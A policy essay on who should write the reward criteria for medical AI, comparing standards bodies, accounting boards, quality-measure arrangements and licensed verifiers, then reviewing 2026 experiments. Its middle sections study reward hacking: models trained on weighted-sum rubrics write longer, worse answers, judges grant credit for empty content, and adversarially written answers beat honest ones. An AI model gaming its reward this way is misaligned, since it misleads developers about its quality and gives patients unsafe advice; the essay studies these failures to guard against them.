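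The emergency measures reduced consensus in the process. Small groups would finish the late drafts, and CEN and CENELEC could publish a standard without a separate final vote if the public enquiry had gone well, according to CEN-CENELEC JTC 21's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called the package exceptional. MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) reported that several of the key people involved opposed it.

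EN 18286 would do little to settle what a reward model should reward. It covers a company's quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as not specific to any sector. A vendor could document its training procedures perfectly and still train on a rubric that scores tips on fluids above advice to seek urgent care. The other nine areas in the Commission's request, which include risk management, data quality and human oversight, are similarly general. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots. It relies instead on a voluntary code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

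The Commission's checklist for harmonised standards would also be hard for a proposed rubric to meet. Tests should be reproducible, and the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices. Liu and colleagues got quite different models from the same medical rubrics when they changed the judge model, so a standard would probably have to specify the judge, or at least how closely it must agree with clinicians.

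### A private board with public backing

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has had the legal power to set accounting rules for public companies since the 1930s, but it leaves most of the writing to a private body. Since 1973 that body has been the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB).

1. An investor, company or auditor brings the board a problem, such as how to account for leases, and the board decides whether to take it on.
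2. The board's staff research the options. Its seven full-time members, who have to cut their ties with former employers, discuss them in public meetings.
3. The board publishes a draft, takes comments, revises the text and adopts it by majority vote.
4. The SEC recognises the board's standards as authoritative. It presumes that accounts are misleading if they depart from those standards, unless the SEC has provided otherwise.
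5. Public companies pay an annual fee, scaled to their market value, which funds the board. The SEC reviews the fee each year.

Congress created the fee in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the collapse of Enron. Before that, the board had relied partly on contributions from the accounting firms and companies that had to apply its rules. The SEC can still overrule the board. In 1978 it declined to impose the board's chosen method for oil and gas companies, which would have made them record the cost of dry wells as an expense immediately.

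A reward board set up like the FASB could employ clinicians and engineers full-time, funded by a levy on AI vendors. That would address the funding problem better than anything a medical society could arrange alone. Unlike the FASB, the board would also need computing power to test its criteria on real models.

Step 4 is the hard part to copy. An auditor can check a company's books to see whether it treated a lease correctly, but would need access to the training run to check that a vendor had trained on the board's rubric with the right weights and formula. The arrangement also depends on statute, because vendors could set up a board voluntarily, but only a legislature could make unwilling vendors pay for it.

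### Owner, endorser and payer

American healthcare splits control over quality measures between three parties. One widely used measure is the share of patients with high blood pressure whose latest reading is below 140/90. The National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), a non-profit, wrote, owns and updates this measure.

The owner can submit a measure for endorsement to an independent body under a federal contract. The National Quality Forum held this contract until 2023, when the research organisation Battelle took over. Committees that include clinicians, patients and measurement experts assess whether the measure matters to health, gives reliable and valid results, and uses data that hospitals can collect without too much trouble. The public can comment and appeal, and the endorser reviews the measure again after a few years. However, the Forum had a conflict-of-interest scandal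 over one of its committee chairs.

The third party is Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. Its managers publish a list of the measures they are considering, get advice from outside groups and then decide through public rule-making which ones will affect payments. Blood-pressure control counts towards the star ratings of private Medicare plans, and plans with at least four stars earn a bonus. Medicare's managers normally prefer endorsed measures, but the law lets them use others if they explain why.

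The same split could work for a rubric.

| Role | Blood-pressure measure | Rubric for feverish babies |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | NCQA | A paediatric society, which writes and updates the criteria |
| Endorser | National Quality Forum, later Battelle | An independent laboratory, which trains a small model on the rubric and examines its answers |
| Payer | Medicare | Hospitals and insurers, which buy only models that meet the endorsed standard |

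I find this the more promising of the two arrangements for medicine because it could start without a new law. A few large hospital groups could write the requirement into their contracts, and an owner that failed to keep its criteria up to date could lose the endorsement. But tying payment to a score also gives people a reason to game it, as insurers and hospitals have done with endorsed measures. Free public chatbots have no comparable payer to impose the requirement. In law, the nearest equivalents to the hospital groups are probably corporate clients and malpractice insurers.

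### What the AI consortia have produced

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) brings together hospital systems, technology companies and other health organisations. In September 2025, CHAI and the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI. The guidance recommends that hospitals set up a governance structure, protect patients' data, tell patients about AI where appropriate, check tools for bias, monitor their performance, report safety incidents confidentially and train staff. The two organisations planned to follow it with detailed playbooks and a certification scheme.

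Accreditation gives the Joint Commission unusual influence over hospitals, so this guidance could fairly quickly come to work like public regulation. But almost all of it concerns the deployer. A hospital that follows it will notice sooner if a chatbot keeps giving bad advice about feverish babies, but it still can't change what the vendor rewards. CHAI's other main product is a model card, a short form where developers describe a tool's intended use, training data, known risks and test results.

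Financial consortia have concentrated on risk management too. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, convened a group called Veritas in 2019. Its members developed methods and open-source software for checking whether systems such as credit-scoring models treat customers fairly. A later project, MindForge, has worked with banks and technology companies on the risks of generative AI and produced a handbook for managing them. FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, publishes a catalogue of AI risks, such as leaked client data and invented facts, with controls that a bank can apply. Its contributors include large banks and cloud companies that compete with one another, which at least shows that rivals will write shared rules about security.

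None of these groups has published a reward model for professional work, or a rubric intended for training one. The closest is a fairness check on credit scores, which a developer could turn into a reward, but it doesn't help judge whether investment advice is good.

A broader consortium, MLCommons, has gone as far as writing a test, the AILuminate benchmark. It covers twelve kinds of hazard, including unsafe specialist advice on subjects such as health, law and money. Members agreed on standards for acceptable answers, and a set of AI models applies them. MLCommons keeps the official questions secret and publishes others for practice, so it already runs the kind of held-out test a reward author would need. But its members had an easier task than a reward author would, because they only had to agree on which answers are unacceptable, whereas a reward also has to rank the acceptable ones.

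### Licensed private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed another way to divide the work in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Governments would set the outcomes they want and license private companies to achieve them. AI developers would have to buy oversight from one of these companies, and the companies would compete to find cheaper and better methods.

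A government might limit how often a medical model wrongly reassures the parents of a seriously ill baby, say to fewer than 1 conversation in 1,000. One licensed regulator might inspect the vendor's rubrics, another might test thousands of simulated conversations, and a third might supply its own reward model. The government would check their results and withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients kept exceeding the limit. Officials would need to know how to measure bad advice, but not how to train a model to avoid it.

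California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have had the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Certification would have been voluntary, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. The bill stalled in the state senate's appropriations committee. Fathom, a non-profit that supported it, has since promoted the idea in other states under the name "independent verification organisations".

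Vendors might choose the most lenient verifier, much as banks before the 2008 crisis could shop around for a favourable credit rating. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by monitoring outcomes. That seems plausible for missed infections in babies, because hospital records would eventually reveal the errors. It seems much less plausible for retirement advice, because errors surface late and losses could be due to a falling market. For such advice, the government would have to judge verifiers by their methods instead.

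### Slow work and large members

Europe's experience is the best evidence for the complaint that consensus takes too long. The Commission waited almost three and a half years between its request and the first citation, and vendors replaced their leading models several times in that period. Defenders can fairly reply that harmonised standards are an extreme case, because companies and authorities will argue over their wording in court and drafters have reason to be careful. A voluntary rubric could start with less. A consortium could also reserve the full procedure for principles, such as which babies need urgent care, and let a small staff turn them into criteria for individual questions. The FASB similarly has a task force deal with narrow, urgent accounting problems, subject to the board's approval.

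Differences in size are harder to deal with, because a large company can send experts to every meeting for years, while a patients' group may have one volunteer. Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group whose complaint led to the European Ombudsman's inquiry, argued that a few large companies dominate the work on AI standards. These choices are also not purely technical. When the Ombudsman opened the inquiry, she noted that the private bodies would have to make broad discretionary decisions.

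The Commission replied that the work needs industry's expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards. It also cited a questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. A headcount is weak evidence of influence, and "independents" could include consultants with undisclosed clients. The Commission keeps no official figures and cannot see the experts' employers on the committee's internal platform. A better point in the Commission's favour is that a small-business association chairs the working group responsible for EN 18286, the only standard the Commission has cited so far.

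The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (November 2026) found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness.

Public money can help the weaker members take part. The EU's StandICT programme has given more than €7 million to over 900 experts working on digital standards, or roughly €8,000 each. That might cover travel and some weeks of work, but it won't match a company that employs people full-time. The FASB pays its members a salary and doesn't ask them to represent anyone, which is more expensive and probably more effective.

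Another problem for a consortium that wrote rewards is that some of its large members would be the vendors. Their engineers would know better than anyone else which criteria a model can satisfy with a bad answer, and they might have little reason to tell the others. The other members would also need the right to inspect training runs, or they would struggle to find out whether a vendor that voted for the shared rubric was using it.

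## Whether writing the criteria is enough to control the model

Most of the proposals for professional bodies, regulators and consortia have an outsider write the criteria and the vendor do the engineering. This suits a paediatric society, which has medical expertise but no engineers. But it gives the society control only if training on good criteria reliably produces good answers, and several experiments from 2026 suggest that it often doesn't.

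### The same criteria with different formulas

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) is the most direct test of whether writing the criteria is enough. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model with about four billion parameters, on medical questions that each came with a rubric of roughly 30 criteria. The reward was the weighted sum of the scores on those criteria.

They measured the result with two scores from HealthBench. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria for each question, the same kind of checklist the model trained on. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote and agreed on, which the researchers kept out of training. These criteria cover whether the answer gets the main decision right for this person, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly.

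| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, key criteria count triple | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, one criterion added | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Same criteria in groups, word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One mark for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric (the full method) | 36.8 | 35.0 |

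Training on the weighted sum raised coverage by more than five points and cut appropriateness by more than half. Most of that drop came within the first 50 of 300 training steps. A developer who looked only at coverage, the figure researchers usually publish, would have thought the training was going well.

The trained model's answers were about four times as long as the untrained model's, but length was probably not the main problem. When the researchers halved the length limit, the answers became 42 percent shorter but hardly more appropriate. Tripling the weight of the most important criteria didn't help either, so a professional society may not be able to protect its priorities by adjusting the weights.

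Changing how the criteria were combined into a score recovered about a third of the loss. The researchers sorted each question's criteria into two to five groups, without changing the wording, and told the judge to give credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description that ends by naming a failure, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's points. ProRubric still left the model well below where it started. Points from different groups still add up, so the model still gains by writing more.

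An AI model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored both measures, rather than clinicians. Its agreement with physicians on HealthBench's own check is 0.62, slightly below the average physician's 0.65. The size of the fall also depends on the judge. With a judge from the same family as the training judge, the loss was 8 points instead of 28, and with GPT-5.6-luna, the score fell from 33.7 to 14.4. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna compared answers side by side without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model in 66 and 94 percent, respectively, of the pairs they could decide. The direction of the result therefore looks reliable, though its exact size is uncertain.

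Professional bodies could also object that an AI system wrote the training criteria, and that a careful professional society might have drafted better ones. The added criterion in the table supports this objection. It required answers to address the question, stay within scope and suit the person asking. Adding it raised appropriateness by about 8 points with the weighted sum still in place, nearly as much as grouping did. The researchers mainly blame aggregation, but their results suggest that the gaps in the criteria matter about as much.

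### Why the weighted sum favours the worse answer

In the invented example of the feverish baby, Answer A sends the baby to urgent care and Answer B doesn't. Grouping the rubric's urgent care item (10 of the 27 points) with its question about age and temperature (5 points) was enough to put Answer A ahead.

Grouping also changes what the model gains by improving. With a weighted sum, each criterion pays a fixed rate, however hard it is to meet. With groups, and assuming the model meets each criterion independently of the others, the rate is

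(group's points ÷ all points) × (chance that the answer meets the rest of the group)

Suppose the model asks about age and temperature in 90 percent of its answers but recommends urgent care in only 20 percent. Under the weighted sum, a 10-point rise in urgent-care recommendations adds 0.037 to its average reward, twice as much as an equal rise in asking about age and temperature. With groups, it adds 0.050 (15/27 × 0.9 × 0.1), four and a half times as much as an equal rise in asking those questions. Grouping therefore gives the model a much stronger incentive to learn the difficult part.

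The researchers found the bad incentive in their real rubrics before training anything. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and scored them again. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, and adding an unnecessary high-risk test did not lower it at all. After grouping, merely naming an item no longer raised the reward. A society could run this check on its own rubric with just a judge model and some sample answers.

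One of the real test questions reads, in full, "My baby has a fever." The model trained on the weighted sum replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One criterion is that a referral should not be so wordy that it distracts the parent from seeking care. The ProRubric model's reply was about half as long and met both criteria.

### Errors that nobody wrote down

A society that also controlled the formula would still depend on its members to anticipate everything that could go wrong. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Rubrics Fail*. They took answers that OpenAI's o3 had written to questions from HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks, and had another model insert one mistake into each, such as a wrong dose or a drug the patient shouldn't take. Then they scored both versions with the same rubric and judge.

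The scores often stayed the same. In one example, an answer with a hundredfold overdose scored about as well as the safe original. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, looked at 117 of the pairs, and in 80 percent of their reviews they thought the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

Rubrics did better when they named the fact to check. In a separate test with very specific rubrics, the correct answer scored higher than a convincing false one 79 percent of the time, counting ties as half. When the researchers removed the fact-checking criteria, this fell to 66 percent, and the share of ties rose from 3.6 to 39 percent. Professional bodies are well placed to supply such facts, but they can't list every wrong dose of every drug. Farrow and colleagues found that checking answers against retrieved sources caught some errors that rubrics missed, but it also flagged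 some unaltered answers.

A society that writes general principles and lets a vendor's model turn them into criteria takes on another risk, because that model can make mistakes. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven AI models to write rubrics for questions that the supplied documents could not answer. One question demanded the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, although the documents reported no prevention trials. A rubric by Claude Sonnet gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", as if the lack of evidence proved that the drug had no effect. An answer of 0.0 percent scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer that no probability could be derived scored 36.

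The researchers then had a strong AI model attack each rubric by writing whatever answer would score best. Across 150 tasks, it found a dishonest answer that scored at least as well as the honest one in 8 to 26 percent of cases, depending on which model had written the rubric. On 45 especially hard tasks, the attack worked against 36 percent of the rubrics from the best rubric-writing model. It never worked against rubrics based faithfully on a list of the claims that the evidence did and didn't permit.

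The exact rates are uncertain, because changing only the setup that decided whether an answer was dishonest moved the rate for one generator's rubrics from 33 to 76 percent. Still, a society can't check every generated criterion, and the contrast suggests that its experts' time is best spent writing down what the evidence doesn't support and checking the criteria for questions where the right answer is that nobody knows.

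### Judges that give credit for missing content

A well-written criterion also fails if the judge model marks it as met when it isn't. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, give the example of a patient who asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived. The model only said that guidelines differ between regions, and the judge gave it credit anyway.

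The researchers call this "vacuous credit" and found it was common. They collected 1,000 responses that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met the criterion, leaving the generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0 percent of the cases where it had done so before, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8 percent. When the researchers trained a model with either judge, the reward rose while the scores from a panel of three stronger judges fell.

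Better wording is part of the remedy, and an outside author can provide it. A criterion that says the answer "asks for" the patient's location is harder to satisfy with an empty remark than one that says it "considers" it. Fan and Yoon also had the judge give three marks for each criterion, and counted only the lowest: whether the answer satisfies the criterion, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it. Together with changes to the training questions and weights, this improved results on the hard part of HealthBench by 2.5 to 3.2 points over ordinary rubric training.

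Stronger judges should make fewer mistakes, but using one to grade every training answer is expensive. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they also had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, grade the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Both judges' scores rose at first. Claude's peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72 percent. Two vendors could therefore use identical criteria, weights and formulas, and the one that trained longer could still end up with the worse model.

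Yang and colleagues reduced the decline by ignoring a random 30 to 50 percent of the criteria at each step, so that the same trick wouldn't be rewarded every time. With about half the criteria dropped, Claude's average score late in training was 30.1 percent instead of 28.2. The gain is small, but it matters for anyone drafting a licence. A society might well require the vendor to apply every criterion at every step, which would forbid this technique even though it makes the society's rubric work better.

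### Values inherited from the base model

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and the reward model keeps some of that model's preferences. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models of the older kind, which learn from comparisons between answers. Each was built from either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The researchers asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded how highly each reward model scored every word in its vocabulary.

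Reward models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "friends". When one developer trained a reward model on each base with the same preference data, the Llama version scored variations of "Freedom" highest, while the Gemma version gave its highest scores to variations of "Love".

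The researchers then trained their own pairs of reward models with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed only during the first third of training. Removing most of the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and reward models built on a third base, Qwen, still differed from both after that much data. A professional body that collected a few thousand comparisons from its members would probably adjust the base model's values more than replace them.

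The study used one-word answers, which are very different from medical advice, and it did not test judge models that apply a written rubric. A criterion such as "sends the baby to urgent care" leaves little room for the judge model's trained values to affect the score. A single mark for the whole answer leaves much more, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that this approach did about as well as ProRubric. An outside author may therefore face a trade-off, because judging the answer as a whole makes it harder to gain points without improving the answer but gives whoever trained the judge more influence over the decision. This could matter when, for example, an elderly patient wants to stop treatment and the family wants to continue.

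### Antibiotics within four hours

American hospitals have had a similar experience with human staff. In the early 2000s, reasonable evidence showed that pneumonia patients did better with prompt treatment. Today's Hospitalist's *The case for faster treatment for community acquired pneumonia* describes a study of nearly 14,000 Medicare patients. Among those who had not already taken antibiotics, 6.8 percent of the patients treated within four hours died in hospital, compared with 7.4 percent of the others. From 2004, hospitals publicly reported how many of their pneumonia patients received antibiotics within four hours of arrival.

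The measure counted only patients who left hospital with a diagnosis of pneumonia. Suppose ten people arrive with a bad cough and four of them have pneumonia. A hospital that immediately gives antibiotics to all ten people scores 100 percent. A hospital that waits for X-rays, and so treats one of the four after five hours, scores 75 percent. Neither score counts the six people who didn't need the drugs, just as no criterion in the medical rubrics penalised an unnecessary test.

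Some hospitals seem to have responded as this arithmetic predicts. Kanwar, Brar and colleagues found in *Misdiagnosis of community-acquired pneumonia and inappropriate utilization of antibiotics* that, at one hospital, the share of suspected cases with a final diagnosis of pneumonia fell from 75.9 percent in 2003 to 58.9 percent in 2005. Antibiotic use per patient rose, and mortality didn't change significantly. Welker found that diagnoses became less accurate after the target tightened from eight hours to four, while the average wait for antibiotics fell only from 167 to 158 minutes. American Medical News (2008) mentions research that tied overuse of antibiotics under the measure to a severe outbreak of *Clostridium difficile*, a gut infection, at a small rural hospital.

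But it is not clear that the measure led to overtreatment across the country. *Reporting Hospitals' Antibiotic Timing in Pneumonia* (2009) examined 13,042 emergency visits for respiratory symptoms in a national sample. After public reporting began, pneumonia diagnoses rose from 10 to 11 percent of visits and antibiotic use rose from 34 to 35 percent, but neither change was statistically significant. High-scoring hospitals mainly had shorter waits for all patients, which is a real improvement. The article also cites an earlier study of hospitals with money at stake, in which those with higher scores gave more antibiotics to patients with conditions such as asthma and heart failure.

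A model in training is more like the hospitals with money at stake, and is probably an extreme case. A doctor has other reasons not to give a useless drug, including conscience, colleagues and the patient's objections. Little besides the score shapes a model's behaviour during training, so the model could learn to routinely exploit a gap that a few hospitals exploited.

The National Quality Forum, which endorsed such measures, withdrew its support for the four-hour version in April 2007 because of unintended consequences and endorsed a six-hour version instead. But Medicare had written the four-hour version into its payment rules, and *Change in Composition of the National Inpatient Hospital Quality Pneumonia Measure Set* (Poyer, 2008) reports that Medicare could not retire it until January 2009. Quality Reporting Center's *IQR Program Rule History* lists the removal of the six-hour version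 under 2012.

In *Public Reporting of Antibiotic Timing in Patients with Pneumonia* (2008), Wachter and colleagues drew five lessons from the episode. The most relevant here is to be careful when applying results from patients with a known diagnosis to patients without one. The evidence came from patients with pneumonia, but the pressure fell on doctors who didn't yet know who had it. Rubric authors can make the same mistake if they write criteria knowing the diagnosis, when the model will have to answer a worried parent who has given it only five words.

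### What an outside author needs besides the criteria

Aggregation is the easiest part to take over. ProRubric's groups and failure clauses are text that the judge reads, so a paediatric society could write them along with the criteria and require the vendor to use them. A society with good example answers could also ask the vendor to train on them. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a model that learned to imitate high-scoring answers reached 66.3 on appropriateness, above the untrained model's 54.1, but lost nearly 6 points on a medical exam.

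An outside organization that writes the criteria should be able to reject a judge model, but it doesn't need to own one. Fan and Yoon's deletion test and Farrow and colleagues' planted errors would both work as screening tests. A professional society could refuse any judge that gives credit for empty answers or overlooks a hundredfold overdose, and repeat the tests when the vendor switches judges.

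The held-out test is the most important part for an outside author to keep. In all three sets of training experiments, training rewards rose despite the damage to the model, and the researchers found that damage only by grading answers with criteria or judges that the training had not used. A test also catches problems caused by things an outsider will rarely control, such as the base model and the length of the training run. It should use a different judge from the one in training and compare the new model with the version before training, and clinicians should read at least a sample of the answers.

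A vendor has little reason to worry about a test if it can ignore the result, so whoever writes the criteria also needs some power over release. A regulator could refuse to approve a medical device. A professional body can't do that, but it can let a vendor use its name and criteria only if the model passes. No vendor is likely to let a paediatric society hold back a general chatbot over its advice on fevers, but it might agree to keep the previous version in its health product until the new one passes. A society with limited bargaining power would do better to press for that than for control over every weight.

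## Whose judgement counts when professionals disagree

A paediatric society could win all of these rights and its members could still disagree about what a good answer is. A vendor, regulator or consortium would have the same problem, because it would be consulting the same profession. HealthBench gives some idea of how much physicians disagree, since OpenAI had two or more of them grade many of the same answers and published the grades.

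### Two doctors, one answer

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, February 2026) analysed 60,896 grades from 186 physicians. The grades covered 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion, which the physicians marked as met or not met. They disagreed on 22.5 percent of the cases, which is better than chance, though not by a huge margin. The physicians marked 77 percent of criteria as met overall, and two people marking criteria as met at random at that rate would have disagreed about 35 percent of the time (2 × 0.77 × 0.23).

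Borgohain and Mariathas then divided the variance in the grades by its source.

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Which physician was grading | 2.4% |
| Which criterion they were applying | 15.8% |
| Unexplained | 81.8% |

The top row means that few physicians were consistently strict or lenient. When the researchers removed the votes of seven outliers, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. The bottom row includes real differences between answers, since some plainly met a criterion and others plainly didn't, and these differences aren't disagreement. The rest mixes physicians' reactions to particular answers with chance, and nobody can separate the two because no physician graded the same case twice. Chance could matter a lot. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined biopsies showing atypical breast cells repeated their own earlier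 diagnosis only 53 percent of the time.

Medical specialty and the wording of the criterion explained very little of the disagreement between physicians. Missing information was a better predictor. Physicians disagreed on 28.0 percent of cases when a question left out context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2 percent when nothing was uncertain, so the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high. When the medicine itself was uncertain, they disagreed on 13.4 percent, almost the same as when nothing was uncertain. Doctors can probably agree that an answer should say when the medical answer isn't known. Even so, these categories of uncertainty together explained only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement. Just two physicians graded each case in 94 percent of the data.

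This is mostly good news for a vendor with a hired panel. Swapping one qualified physician for another would barely change the grades, and members of an official committee would probably disagree about as often if they graded alone. But these physicians were applying existing criteria, so the analysis doesn't show that a different panel would have written the same ones.

A committee's advantage is that its members meet and can agree on how an answer should handle missing information. For example, the message "My baby has a fever" doesn't give the baby's age. A committee could require the answer both to ask for the age and to recommend urgent care if the baby is under three months old. Graders would then have less to guess. A vendor could get the same benefit by paying its panel to meet.

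Agreement also rises when judgements are cruder. Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, had 15 clinicians rate health-related answers, images and documents on a four-point scale. Pairs of clinicians gave the same rating between 31 and 53 percent of the time, depending on the task. When the researchers merged the scale into "agree" and "disagree", this rose to between 59 and 80 percent, partly because two options leave less room to differ. But crude judgements alone aren't enough for a reward, which has to distinguish a good answer from a slightly better one. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split over borderline ones.

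### What guidelines can settle

Following published guidelines instead of whichever physicians happen to be available only partly solves the problem, because many recommendations rest on weak evidence. American heart guidelines grade the evidence from A (several randomised trials, or an analysis combining them) to C (limited data or expert opinion). Fanaroff and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in 2019 that only 8.5 percent of recommendations in the main American heart guidelines were level A, while 41.5 percent were level C. Cardiology has more large trials than most specialties, so guidelines in many other fields probably rest on weaker evidence.

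For a level C recommendation, choosing the guideline over a hired panel largely means choosing one group of experts over another. The guideline's experts have at least met, declared their interests and published their reasons. But an equally official body may disagree with them, as US health officials and medical societies disagree over vaccines. Whoever writes the reward then has to pick a side or reward answers that report the dispute.

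AI models also do worst where the evidence behind guidelines is weakest. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, asked models whether evidence supported each of about 2,580 American Heart Association recommendations. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the answer key 94 percent of the time. Of its 158 errors, 101 concerned recommendations based on limited data or expert opinion, and only three concerned level A recommendations, which have the strongest evidence. Level A recommendations may be rare in this set, but if they made up 8.5 percent of it too, an even spread of errors would have put about 13 in that group.

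In 132 of these 158 errors, the model answered "unknown" where the key had "yes". That answer is defensible when a recommendation rests on expert opinion. A developer who used the committee's verdicts as reference answers would train the model to leave out doubts that the committee itself had recorded in its evidence grade.

The models were overconfident on another part of the test, which used questions from systematic reviews. GPT-5 correctly identified only 37 percent of the questions on which the review had found no evidence either way. The exact figure is uncertain because an AI model wrote these questions and their answers, and human reviewers accepted about 85 percent of those they checked. Still, the result suggests that a guideline-based reward should penalise false certainty as well as needless doubt, which it could not do with an answer key of only yes and no answers.

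### Rubrics for two cents

If clinicians agree only moderately with one another, an AI model might write the rubrics just as well for less money. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues tested this in April 2026 at Canvas Medical, whose software turns recorded consultations into medical notes. For each of 823 cases, two clinicians independently wrote a rubric and OpenAI's o3 wrote a third. An AI judge then used each rubric to score ten notes from each of seven versions of the software.

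The researchers compared the resulting rankings with Kendall's tau. Ten notes make 45 pairs, and tau is the share of pairs that two rubrics rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0.

| Software version | Agreement between two clinicians' rubrics | Agreement between a clinician's and the AI model's |
|---|---|---|
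| 1 to 4 | 0.47 to 0.57 | 0.34 to 0.44 |
| 5 to 7 | 0.38 to 0.43 | 0.42 to 0.46 |

For the last three versions, the AI model matched the clinicians' agreement with one another. Each of its rubrics cost about $0.02, compared with about $29.50 in working time for a clinician's. A professional society whose main contribution is its members' time should take this seriously.

But about two-thirds of the change between the rows came from clinicians agreeing less with each other. The later versions wrote better notes, so most scores bunched near the top, leaving little difference to rank. The AI model's agreement with clinicians rose slightly, which the bunching cannot explain. A tau of 0.42 is only modest agreement, since it means that two rubrics put about 71 percent of pairs in the same order. Shah and colleagues note that two rubrics can also rank notes identically while emphasising different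 clinical matters.

The task was also unusually favourable to an AI author. A good note accurately records the consultation, and people can settle most disagreements about accuracy by checking the transcript. Nobody had to decide whether the patient should have had the treatment. The study covered one company's product, and that company funded the study and employed or contracted four of its nine authors. The researchers used the rubrics only to rank finished notes, and training a model on the rubrics would be a much harder test.

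Canvas accepted a clinician's rubric only if the AI judge, using it, scored the clinician's favourite note above the least favourite in repeated runs. Only 3,060 of the 5,797 rubrics passed. Clinicians can evidently recognise a good note but often fail to turn their reasons into criteria that a judge model can apply. Their time may be better spent ranking examples and checking AI-written criteria against those rankings. However, Canvas needed the clinicians' rubrics to find out whether the cheap AI-written ones were any good.

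### Whose values the reward takes

Some disagreements would remain even if every doctor had the same facts. Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School has argued for several years that medical AI cannot avoid adopting somebody's values. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024), which he co-wrote, describes a healthy 14-year-old boy who is short for his age and might be given growth hormone. Kohane and his colleagues instructed GPT-4 to take the view of the boy's doctor, insurer and parents in turn. The doctor, insurer and parents could all accept that two years of daily injections might add 2 cm at most, and still disagree about whether that is worth the trouble, risk and money.

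Decision analysis, which doctors have used since the 1950s, separates the probability of an outcome from its value to the person concerned. Trials can estimate the probability, but the value has to come from a person. A reward model that scores "treat" above "don't treat" combines the two, so it contains somebody's valuation even if its developer didn't think about it. Yu and colleagues note that the preferences used to train InstructGPT came from about 40 contractors.

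The organisation that deploys a model may have its own preferences. HealthManagement's *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* summarises a 2026 paper by Goldberg, Kohane and colleagues with the hypothetical case of a 60-year-old man with lower back pain. A system shaped by a hospital that earns money from each scan recommends an MRI, while one tuned by an insurer recommends waiting and physical therapy. Both recommendations are medically defensible, so a panel of doctors checking for errors would pass both.

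The same paper asked clinicians whether to place a feeding tube in a young woman with anorexia who was refusing food supplements. They split, with 53 percent putting the duty to prevent harm first and 47 percent her autonomy. Training can turn such a narrow majority into a nearly uniform policy. Suppose 53 of 100 labellers prefer the answer that recommends the tube. In a reward model that learns from comparisons, that answer gets a lead of ln(53/47), or about 0.12. If the developers train the language model fully against this reward, with a penalty of strength β for straying from its starting point, the result is

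new odds = old odds × e^(lead/β)

With β at 0.05, a model that began undecided ends up recommending the tube about 92 percent of the time, so its advice rarely reflects the view held by the 47 percent.

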